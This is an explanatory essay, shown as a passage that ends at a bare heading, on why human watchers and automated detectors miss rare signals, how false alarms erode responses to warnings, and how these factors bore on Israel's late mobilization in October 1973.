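Recent replications have not settled whether people really lose sensitivity. In an experiment by Feltmate and colleagues, each person took the same long attention test four times, and sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A large comparison of laboratory and online participants found a similar fall. When other researchers reanalyzed those data with a method that allows for lapses, moments when people don't respond at all, they found evidence for lapses but not for lost sensitivity. The stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported of the three changes. Lapses probably explain part of what earlier researchers measured as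 lost sensitivity, and the evidence for a real loss is strongest in fast tasks that rely on memory.

### Tired, bored or sensible

Psychologists explain these changes in three main ways. The first explanation is that watching uses up mental resources, which rest restores. Experiments on the pace of events support it. People detect fewer signals, and their performance declines faster, when events come more quickly, even if the share of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, so that they can't relax in between. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials, until they could spot a target almost without effort, and these people's performance did not decline.

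Exhaustion alone doesn't seem to explain the decline, because harder watching does not always wear people out sooner. Adams and colleagues asked people to watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout. With three displays, however, Jerison found that detection began to fall from the first signal. Later work suggests that a little extra mental demand helps and any more does harm, but nobody has fully reconciled these results.

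Boredom and mind-wandering explain the effect of the phone call in Mackworth's experiment better than exhaustion does, because a call can bring back wandering attention but does not relieve exhaustion. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, also favored motivation after 14 experiments on about 600 National Guard trainees. Rats and jumping spiders get worse at watching tasks too. Nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine reverses the decline in rats, and caffeine helps the spiders, which suggests that falling arousal plays some part.

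On the third view, the watcher is adjusting sensibly to the odds. Participants usually practice with frequent signals and then face much rarer ones in the test. They report too often at first, notice how little is happening, and cut back. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this account, since the number of reports per signal tended to start above one and fall towards one. People who train with frequent signals also detect more signals later, whatever the rate in the test.

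If this account is right, a short decline in the laboratory may hide a larger problem outside it. Someone who has stood a thousand uneventful watches already knows how rare signals are, so their detection may be low from the first minute and hardly fall during the watch. Klein and Feltmate, like Broadbent before them, doubt that any single explanation covers every case.

### When the target is hardly ever there

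Visual search researchers have measured the effect of rarity separately from the effect of time. In a laboratory search for targets such as weapons in baggage, Wolfe and colleagues varied prevalence, the share of images that contain a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets people missed from 7% to 30%. Other experiments with untrained people have found miss rates of 40% or more at a prevalence of 10% or below.

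Much of this low-prevalence effect is a change of criterion, meaning that people need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments on X-ray images of baggage and reports that when targets become rare, hits and false alarms both fall and people decide more quickly that no target is present. Eye-tracking also shows that they look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they can miss a target because they never looked at it, which a lower criterion wouldn't prevent.

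Signal detection theory gives the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest:

k = ln(odds against a signal × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a searcher with a d′ of 2, equal costs and a prevalence of 50%, the odds are 1, k is 0 and the searcher misses 16% of targets. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds are 99 to 1 and k rises to 2.3. The searcher now misses about 90% of targets and is still making the fewest possible errors. Wolfe's participants, who missed 30%, stopped well short of that.

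It is unrealistic to treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best k returns to 0, and the searcher should report as readily as at 50% prevalence. A defender with much to lose therefore wants a low alert threshold, as the break-even rule recommends. But the watcher hardly ever experiences a miss, and has to deal with every false alarm or the colleague it annoys. Money only partly shifts this balance. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

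### From the laboratory to the watch room

Real targets are usually rarer than those in the experiments. North American doctors find three or four cancers in every 1,000 women they screen for breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence in airport baggage checks well below 1%. Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and transport security officers both show it, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers also notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare.

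Miss rates in the field are high, but harder to interpret than those in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Those figures also reflect other difficulties, such as faint tumors, cluttered bags and time pressure. No laboratory experiment that varied only prevalence has produced a miss rate close to 95%, so rarity probably explains only part of the field rates.

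Airport and medical images also stay on the screen until the searcher moves on, whereas a radar blip or a double step of the clock disappears in a moment. The laboratory decline over a watch therefore applies best to brief signals, and the low-prevalence effect to images that a person can study. Military warning involves both brief and lasting signals. A missile launch may appear on a screen for minutes, but troops can build up at a border for months. An analyst who is inattentive one day can look for the buildup again the next, so the danger lies more in a strict criterion for reporting a threat than in inattention.

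Teichner's complaints about the early experiments are still relevant. No study he found met his standards, so he had to relax them to have anything to analyze. Most researchers gave participants very little practice, and few checked how well people could see the signal before the watch began. He also suspected, from sitting through such tests himself, that people cared less with each session. These faults could exaggerate the decline or conceal it. For example, many researchers averaged detections over 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

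An experimenter needs several signals to calculate a hit rate, so even Bergum and Lehr's low signal rate was six an hour. Researchers can't measure a hit rate for a watcher whose signal comes once in ten years. They have to extrapolate from much higher signal rates, and the trend gives no reason to expect that watcher to do well.

The wartime failures that started this research involved trained men with strong motives, so it is hard to dismiss the decline in vigilance as something that only bored volunteers show. Real watchkeepers may also be short of sleep, and a reaction-time test lasting only three minutes can detect the effect of sleep loss.

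### What helps, and by how much

Rest has the best evidence as a way to prevent this decline. In Bergum and Lehr's experiments, trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, pressing a button when a lamp failed to light. Those who watched for 90 minutes without a break got markedly worse, while those who left the booth for 10 minutes after each half hour kept detecting failures at a high, almost constant rate. This happened with both 24 and six failures an hour, with 20 people in each group.

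Giving watchers breaks requires more staff. Covering one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If watchers rest for 10 minutes after every 30, the seat needs 5.6 people, and if they alternate half-hours, as in Mackworth's experiment, it needs 8.4. Even half-hour shifts don't avoid the decline completely, because half of it comes in the first 15 minutes. Employers can offset some of the extra staffing by giving watchers other work between turns, provided that work is not more watching.

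Pairing people helps if they can share what they see. In one of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, two trainees who could talk about the signals kept their joint score high for the full 90 minutes, while people working alone declined. Part of this gain comes from having two chances to catch each signal. If each person catches 70% of signals and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will catch 91%. Trainees who shared a booth but were not allowed to discuss the signals did not do significantly better than people working alone. Their scores were also strongly correlated with their partners', at 0.71 and 0.77 in two experiments, even though the researchers had paired them at random. People seem to pick up a companion's inattention as well as their alertness, so a second watcher helps less than the calculation suggests.

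Supervision was the third remedy that Bergum and Lehr ranked among the most effective, ahead of money, knowing how long the watch would last, and feedback on results. Feedback reduced the decline in performance in Mackworth's experiments, but outside the laboratory nobody can give prompt feedback on a signal that everyone missed.

Planted targets make feedback possible, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having them work in pairs, slowing them down and mixing in more common targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images did no better than having each image screened twice.

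People also miss fewer signals when the signals are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds, and their detection declines less over time for sounds than for lights. Giving the same signal as both a sound and a light works better than either alone. Improving the signal may be the cheapest remedy where the defender designs the alarm, but it doesn't help with signals that an attacker is trying to hide.

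In the formula for the best criterion, higher prevalence lowers the criterion, so planted targets bring more false alarms as well as more hits. For the earlier searcher, with a d′ of 2 and equal costs for both errors, planted targets that raise prevalence from 1% to 10% raise hits from about 10% to 46%. They also raise the share of harmless bags the searcher stops from one in 2,000 to one in 56, and someone has to open each stopped bag.

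## False alarms and what they do to warnings

An automated detector doesn't tire, but if attacks are rare, most of its alarms will be false, even when it is very accurate. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector flags 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 1%.

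Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, produces the same answer. Let b be the base rate, here the share of events that are malicious. H (99%) and F (0.1%) are the hit and false-alarm rates, as before. Then

precision = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F].

With b at 0.001%, harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to 1, so F matters far more than H. Perfect detection would add one real alarm every ten days, while cutting F to a tenth of its value would remove 900 false alarms a day. Precision reaches 50% when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which means F = bH / (1 − b), or about 0.001%. The detector would then have to raise a false alarm on only about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundred times less often than it does now.

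In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare something is when judging what a test result means. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless records. At the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. If it caught every intrusion but raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of alarms would be real.

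That last figure is close to what detectors of the time could achieve. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recalls that the data-mining methods then popular could not get their false-alarm rates below one in 1,000. He thinks the fallacy still misleads people. Axelsson did not expect the problem to go away, because faster computers would produce more harmless records, while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly.

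The base rate also depends on how often the detector checks. Suppose the country in the break-even example, attacked once in ten years, has a warning system with the same 99% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate, and the system gives one verdict a day. Over the decade it will raise three or four false alarms and probably one real one, for a precision of about 21%. If it gives a verdict every hour instead, and its errors are unrelated from one hour to the next, it will raise about 88 false alarms, and its precision will be close to 1%. Checking more often shortens an intruder's dwell time, but it also produces more false alarms unless each check becomes more reliable.

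A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the company's case, one alarm raises the chance that an event is malicious from 0.001% to 1%, and a second alarm from an equally good detector would raise it to 91%. But two detectors often make the same mistake, such as flagging an employee who logs in from a hotel abroad. Waiting for a second signal also uses up warning time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies of this general kind because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

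### Choosing the threshold

The owner of a detector can cut false alarms without buying a better one, by raising the alert threshold and accepting more misses. The company's detector has a sensitivity (d′) of about 5.4, far higher than the human watchers in the earlier examples. If its evidence follows the two bell curves of signal detection theory, moving the threshold has these effects:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Malicious events missed, out of 10 | Precision |
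|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.45 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1.25 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 2.5 | 88% |

The best row depends on the cost of each kind of error. If investigating a false alarm costs $20 and missing a malicious event costs $10,000, the third row is cheapest, at about $6,500 a day, compared with $21,000 for the second and $12,700 for the fourth. If a miss costs $1,000, the fourth row is cheapest. If a miss costs $1 million, the second row is cheapest, and the defender should accept that 99 alarms in 100 will be false.

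A manager who demanded that half of all alarms be real would set the threshold near the fourth row, whatever a miss cost. That choice would double the daily bill if a miss cost 10,000 dollars and multiply it by ten if a miss cost a million. Precision is therefore a poor target, though it indicates how much work each real catch requires. Real data contain more odd but harmless events than a bell curve predicts, so false alarms usually fall more slowly than in the table as the threshold rises.

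Designers of safety equipment tend to set alarm thresholds low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. The alarm sounds at the slightest deviation from normal, and in most cases nothing is wrong. According to the paper, this lowers trust, slows reactions and makes people less likely to respond at all.

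The calculation in the table assumes that somebody answers the thousandth alarm of the day as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted. He had no experiments on computer security to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The cry-wolf effect is a reduced or slower response to warnings after earlier ones have proved false. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported a series of experiments that used threats of electric shock and varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and whether people could protect themselves. In one set-up, participants received three warnings over three minutes and could take protective action at any point before the shock was due.

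Breznitz tracked how afraid people were and whether they protected themselves, and he suspected that the timing of the decision explained how the two were related. Most of those who acted did so immediately after Warning A, although they had three minutes to decide, so he restricted the decision time in the next experiment. If people outside the laboratory decide as early, later and stronger warnings will persuade few of those who dismissed the first. However, fear of a shock from a psychologist, who is unlikely to do serious harm, is a weak substitute for fear of an air raid.

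Response rates are easier to measure when alarms are frequent. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. About 10% answered all or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

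Matching usually does worse than answering every alarm or none. If the alarms all look alike and one in four is real, it is best to answer all of them when 25% exceeds the break-even ratio c / L, and none when it is below. A person who answers a quarter of them at random misses three-quarters of the real events and still responds to many false alarms. The 10% of students who used an all-or-none strategy came closer to following the break-even rule.

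If the company's security staff also answered alarms in proportion to how often they were true, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lead them to answer 1% of alarms and catch about one malicious event in a hundred. With the strictest threshold in the table, they would answer 88% and catch about two-thirds. A defender who expects this behavior should choose a much higher threshold than the costs alone suggest. This reasoning extrapolates far beyond Bliss's data, in which even the least reliable alarms were true a quarter of the time.

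*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* distinguishes compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A driver who brakes at a beep is complying, and one who looks at a phone because nothing has beeped is relying. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to comply less, and failures to warn of real problems give them a reason to rely less.

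When attacks are rare, it is very hard for staff to learn how far to trust the detector's silence. At the company's loosest threshold, about one in 100 million events that trigger no alarm is an attack. At its strictest, the figure is about one in 400,000. Silence looks perfectly reliable to staff at both thresholds, because they will see many false alarms and almost no missed attacks, even if the detector misses a quarter of all attacks.

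Experiments on drivers give less consistent results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that gave more false alarms, and one in which such warnings slowed their responses to critical events. Two other simulator studies found similar compliance whatever the false-alarm rate. Another found a benefit from unreliability, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored the cues at both high and low reliability.

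False alarms also do harm when people notice every one. In four experiments with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that more false alarms made people worse at their other task, either steering to keep a marker on target or holding items in memory. Three-stage alerts, which show how likely a conflict is, did not prevent this.

Hospitals are an extreme everyday example of this problem. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, studies put the share of alarms that are false or clinically insignificant at between 80% and 99%, and staff respond slowly, silence the alarms or disable them. The range includes alarms that were correct but didn't matter, so it overstates how often the machines were wrong, though the difference may matter little to a tired nurse.

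Expertise does little to stop people from ignoring warnings after false alarms. During the 2006 rocket attacks on Israel, Harel, a specialist in alarm design, was editing an article's section on false alarms when a siren sounded. He was used to false alarms, so he kept editing. He noticed afterwards that real and false alarms had sounded the same.

### Tornadoes, hurricanes and fires

Public warnings of natural hazards provide a test in which the danger is real. Weather services usually report a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, which is 100% minus precision. This differs from the false-alarm rate, F, and a detector with a very low F can still have a high false-alarm ratio. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the ratio for American tornado warnings at 74% over the previous five years.

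For a long time, most researchers found that false alarms did little to weaken later warnings. Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods in which earlier false alarms had no clear effect on what people believed or did. Much of that evidence came from hypothetical cases, stated intentions or events in the distant past, and people may say they would take shelter when they wouldn't.

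Later work by the economists Simmons and Sutter found an effect. They compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio in the area each one struck. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded who had taken shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistics don't capture.

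Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done when the warning came. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves, but the county's ratio did not predict how many false alarms they thought they had received. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the stated period, but nobody tells the public which warnings were false, and people defined the term in widely differing ways. For example, a family may think a warning was right because a neighbor in the next county lost a roof. People could still be responding to the ratio through a general impression that they can't put a number on, or some other feature of those counties could affect both the ratio and people's behavior.

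Explaining a false alarm seems to limit the damage it does to later warnings. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones and reports that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond as readily to the next. Mackie compares issuing a warning to buying fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down.

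Her earlier research in Australia suggests that fatigue does not simply build up with each warning. Her thesis, *Warning fatigue*, measured attitudes in bushfire areas from November 2011 to April 2012 and found that false alarms were only one of five components of fatigue, along with trust, over-warning, scepticism and helplessness. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* reports that fatigue reduced attention to warnings but was highest at the start of the season and then fell. The study links this to media reports over the winter about the fires to come, so people were tired of warnings before the official ones began.

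On this evidence, the cry-wolf effect is real but varies with the setting. It is strongest where alarms are frequent, look alike and interrupt other work, as in Bliss's experiment or a hospital ward. It is weaker, and sometimes undetectable, where warnings are occasional and people can check them by looking at the sky or asking a neighbor. Military warning shares features with both settings. An enemy may also cancel an attack if it sees that the defender is ready, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

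### Raising false alarms on purpose

Breznitz distinguished naive dangers, such as storms, from cynical ones, such as enemies, who can deliberately exploit earlier false alarms. The simplest way for an enemy to do this is to attack when false alarms are already common. Axelsson cites security advice from 1948 that an intruder should attack an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms will respond less diligently if it goes off. An intruder who breaks in at night instead faces fewer people who could answer an alarm, but alarms are rarer then.

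An intruder can also create false alarms. A burglar who shakes a fence every night until the guards stop coming out is relying on the cry-wolf effect, but the tactic can work even if the guards aren't tired. Suppose again that answering an alarm costs the company 20 dollars and missing a malicious event costs 10,000. An alarm is worth answering if the chance that it is real exceeds 0.2%, so at a precision of 1% the staff should answer every alarm. If the attacker sets off about 4,000 harmless alarms a day, precision falls below 0.2%, and even an alert, rational defender who can't tell the decoys from real alarms would stop answering.

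An attacker can use a related trick on a detector that learns. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, so it has to learn what is normal. Axelsson notes that an attacker might gradually train such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. The failure is then in the detector, which raises no alarm, rather than in staff who ignore one.

Decoys can backfire, because a burst of unexplained alarms is a sign of attack. In the break-even example, the country's chance of attack on an average day is 0.027%, and full alert is worthwhile above 0.2%. If such bursts come on one ordinary day in a hundred but before one attack in five, a burst raises the chance to about 0.5%, and the country should go on alert. If only one attack in twenty begins this way, the chance rises to about 0.14%, and the country should not. Decoys therefore work best for an attacker when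 few others use them.

An attacker who knows this will spread the decoys over months so that they look like sensor faults. That takes time, and every decoy gives the defender a chance to trace it or to repair the weakness that lets the attacker trigger the alarm. Armies face the same choice when they stage feints. Israel mobilized in May 1973 for a war that did not come that month, which shows that an alarm can be costly whether or not the enemy meant to cause it.

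The best defense against decoys is to find out why each false alarm happened. A guard who knows that wind shook the fence can keep trusting the sensor, and one who finds footprints has more useful information than the alarm alone provides. But investigating takes far longer than resetting the alarm, and a team with a thousand false alarms a day can investigate only a few of them.

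## Israel's mobilization decision in 1973

On October 5 and 6, 1973, Israel's leaders had to decide whether to call up their reserves on evidence that their intelligence chief thought weak. Egypt and Syria attacked at 13:50 on October 6, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, when most reservists were at home. A popular explanation for the late mobilization is that Israel had prepared for a war in May that never came and did not want to pay for another false alarm. Israel has since released minutes and telegrams from those two days, which make it possible to test that explanation against others.

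### Why Israel needed warning

In 1973 just over three million Israeli Jews faced nearly 36 million Egyptians and 7 million Syrians. The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, puts Israeli forces at 275,000, including reserves. About 200,000 of them were reservists, whom Israel could not keep in uniform for long without wrecking its economy. Stern writes in *Between Army, Society and Law* that Israel mobilized 260,000 people at the height of the war and still had about 190,000 of them in uniform in mid-November, at heavy cost to the economy.

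Israel had room to retreat in the south, because the Sinai Desert, captured from Egypt in 1967, put more than 150 kilometers between the Suez Canal and the old border. It had much less room in the north. The Golan Heights, captured from Syria in the same war, are only about 25 kilometers across at their widest, and the towns of Galilee lie just below them.

The army's plans therefore relied on warning. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, intelligence was supposed to give at least two days' notice, enough to call up the reservists and move them to the fronts. In 1972, military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days was much more likely. Until the reserves arrived, a few regular units would have to hold the line. On the Golan, they had 177 tanks and 50 guns against 1,400 Syrian tanks and 1,000 guns. Along the canal, 450 soldiers held 16 small forts, with a single armored division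 of 290 tanks behind them.

### Alarms that passed

In February 1960, after clashes on the Israeli-Syrian border, Egypt, then united with Syria in one state, moved its army into Sinai while Israel had hardly any troops in the south. Israel noticed late and rushed forces there in an operation code-named Rotem, and both sides stood down without a war. When Egyptian troops entered Sinai in May 1967, many Israeli officers at first expected the same outcome, but war followed within three weeks.

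The next alarm came in late 1972. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* says that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. On December 1, Zeira told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted this estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Sadat dropped the plan within weeks.

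In April 1973 reports pointed to an attack in mid-May. According to minutes described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*, Zeira passed on the warnings on April 24 but called an attack in May unlikely. He reasoned that Egypt had no chance of winning and was only trying to make the world believe it wanted war. Elazar and the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, prepared for an attack anyway. The army had declared an alert called Blue-White on April 16. It redeployed units, called up a limited number of reservists and brought forward work on new formations.

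No attack came in May, and the army ended the alert in August. Published figures for its cost range from about $10 million to about $35 million, perhaps partly because some authors count equipment that the army would have bought later anyway. Even the higher figure, spread over roughly four months, comes to about $300,000 a day, so Blue-White was much cheaper than a full mobilization. Not all of the money was wasted. *Accelerating Force Build-up in the IDF on the Eve of Wars* (2011), an article in an Israeli army journal, treats the alert as the start of half a year of preparations for the October war.

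Blue-White was a false alarm only in the sense that no attack came in May. Qoshe's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country and career* (2025) explains that Sadat had intended to attack that month but postponed because Syria's president, Hafez Assad, wanted time to absorb new Soviet tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. Zeira had correctly predicted that no attack would come then, but for the wrong reason.

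### Hiding a war in an exercise

In late September, Cairo announced an exercise along the canal for October 1 to 7. Large convoys arrived every night behind the sand ramparts that blocked the Israelis' view, and the noise of tractors kept soldiers in the forts awake. Such activity had become familiar. Saad el-Shazly, then the Egyptian chief of staff, wrote in his memoirs that his army had already called up and released reservists 22 times that year.

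Egypt could not hide so many troops, but it concealed their purpose. Sadat chose the date on September 25 and told his war minister only on October 2. Most of the soldiers who crossed the canal learned about the war on the morning of the attack. Israeli intelligence also missed a change in Sadat's aims. In October 1972 he had told his commanders that he wanted a limited war, in which Egypt would seize a strip of the east bank under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles and then negotiate for the rest of Sinai.

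On September 25, King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew to meet Meir near Tel Aviv and told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in. He gave no date, and Zeira and his deputy dismissed the warning as too vague. Dayan also thought war unlikely, but he visited the Golan the next day and sent the Seventh Armored Brigade there, which doubled the number of Israeli tanks in the area.

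According to a Mossad telegram sent on October 6 and translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, an Egyptian source told the Israelis that Cairo was surprised by their lack of response. The Egyptians had two explanations, both partly right. Either the Israelis were confident enough to wait and destroy the Egyptian army when it attacked, or they did not understand how serious the situation was.

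### October 5

During the night of October 4, Soviet aircraft began flying the families of Soviet advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which military exercises do not normally require. Israel National News reports that Zeira told the General Staff he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries. According to The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment*, analysts counted 1,350 tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces on the Egyptian side of the canal and estimated 100,000 troops there. Dayan remarked, "You can get a stroke just from the numbers."

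Five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria for military intelligence now thought that war was certain or highly likely. Ministers and commanders did not know this, because the department gave them a single estimate, which still put the likelihood of war as "low".

Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert but did not call up the reserves. His deputy, Israel Tal, tried to persuade him to do both. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Tal told him that it would be a shame to waste money and spoil people's holiday with a needless call-up, but a disaster to fail to mobilize before a real attack. His argument was an informal version of the break-even rule. According to Shmuel Even's (2019) INSS study of these two days, Elazar thought war was less likely than peace, and both he and Dayan underestimated the risk that the regular army would fail to hold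 until the reserves came.

Another warning, which the Israelis later called the "golden message", reached Zeira that day, nearly 24 hours before the attack. It indicated that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but The Times of Israel reports that the government did not receive it for more than ten hours. By then it was night, and the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, was in London to meet the Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president.

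### October 6

At 03:50 Meir's military secretary woke her with Zamir's news that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, towards evening. Marwan put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. The Israelis had about ten hours left, although they believed they had fourteen. At 04:30 Elazar told the air force commander to expect war, and at 05:00 he asked for a full mobilization and an air strike. Meir's meeting to decide on both requests did not begin until 08:05.

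According to the minutes summarized in Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, Elazar wanted to call up 200,000 reservists. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, made up of the air force reserves and an armored division for each front, and was willing to call up more during the night. He feared that other countries would treat Israel as the aggressor if it mobilized everyone before a shot had been fired. Elazar replied that they would do so whether Israel called up 70,000 or 200,000, so a smaller call-up would do little to avoid the accusation. He also thought that a large call-up might show the Arabs that they had lost the advantage of surprise.

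They then argued over the air strike. Elazar said Israel could destroy Syria's air force at noon but would need another 30 hours to destroy the missiles. Dayan refused to strike first, "not even five minutes beforehand". Zeira still doubted that Sadat would go to war at all.

Meir sided with Elazar on calling up the reserves and with Dayan against a preemptive air strike. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* quotes her reason for the call-up, that if war came Israel had to be "in the best position possible". Some accounts describe only a partial call-up. According to the minutes, Meir at first favored a gradual one, but Dayan ended the meeting by saying that Elazar should call up the entire reserve. Meir rejected the strike because she expected to need American weapons and was following advice from Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, never to let Israel appear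 to have started a war. At 10:15 she promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, and Kissinger passed this on to the Soviets and Egyptians.

The call-up was too late for the opening battle. Dayan expected that even his smaller force would not assemble until evening or go into action until the next morning. The cabinet was still discussing whether the attack would come at 18:00 or 16:00 when a siren sounded. "So they did surprise us, after all", Meir said. At 18:00 she told the country in a broadcast that Israel had not been surprised. She had received a warning, but most of the army had not yet reached the front.

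Attacking on Yom Kippur helped Egypt and Syria less than they had hoped. Many Israeli soldiers were on leave and the radio was off the air, but the roads were empty and most reservists were at home or in synagogue, so they were easier to collect once the call-up began.

### Did the May alert cause the delay?

In April, Dayan and Elazar prepared for war against Zeira's advice. Insiders then praised Zeira as the only general who had stayed calm that spring, and according to Qoshe's account, neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him afterwards. In October they faced a similar disagreement and waited.

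This is not quite the cry-wolf effect, because Elazar responded to the alarm of October 6 within an hour or so and asked for everything he could get. After May, however, he and Dayan put more trust in Zeira, who told them that there was nothing to fear. They drew too much from his success, since the blue parrot in his own story would also have been right in May and in December 1972.

The comparison with April is also imperfect. In April the expected attack was weeks away, and the army could prepare gradually at low cost. On October 5 the only useful measure was a mass call-up on the eve of Yom Kippur. We cannot know whether Dayan would have agreed to that without the May alert.

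A theory that Israelis called "the concept" influenced the decision more than Blue-White did, and it was older. Marwan had reported that Sadat would not attack until he had aircraft that could reach Israeli air bases and missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* reports that Zeira and his senior analysts held to this theory until the last moment. Egypt did not have enough of either weapon, so they read each sign of war as a bluff or an exercise. It did not occur to them that Sadat might settle for a war he could fight under the cover of the missiles he already had.

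The Americans might have corrected the error, but they relied heavily on Israel's estimates, so their agreement with Israel provided little independent confirmation. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary, said later that his government had disregarded good intelligence partly because the Israelis assured it that the Arabs would not dare to attack.

Zeira also withheld some evidence that could have changed minds. Besides the golden message, Israel had an emergency warning system behind Egyptian lines, and according to the Pentagon's history, he refused to activate it. Dayan and Meir believed that clear intelligence would reach them at least two days before any attack, so its absence reassured them, although it meant little while the system was off.

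Diplomacy is the best-documented reason for the decisions made on the last morning, since Dayan and Meir both gave it in the minutes. It explains the refusal to strike better than the delay in calling up reserves, because Elazar was not yet pressing for a full mobilization on October 5. The governing party was also campaigning on security for an election at the end of October, which gave it a plausible motive to avoid a panic, but Dayan did not mention this in his case against a full call-up.

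Without the false alarm in May, Elazar and Dayan might have pushed Zeira harder on October 5. But the concept, the missing evidence and their confidence in the regular army would all have remained. Doran, in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, goes further, arguing that even leaders who knew the attack was coming would have underestimated its force and might not have acted very differently. Reports on the evening of October 6 support his first point, as they were so optimistic that the government expected to counter-attack within two or three days.

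### What the commission found

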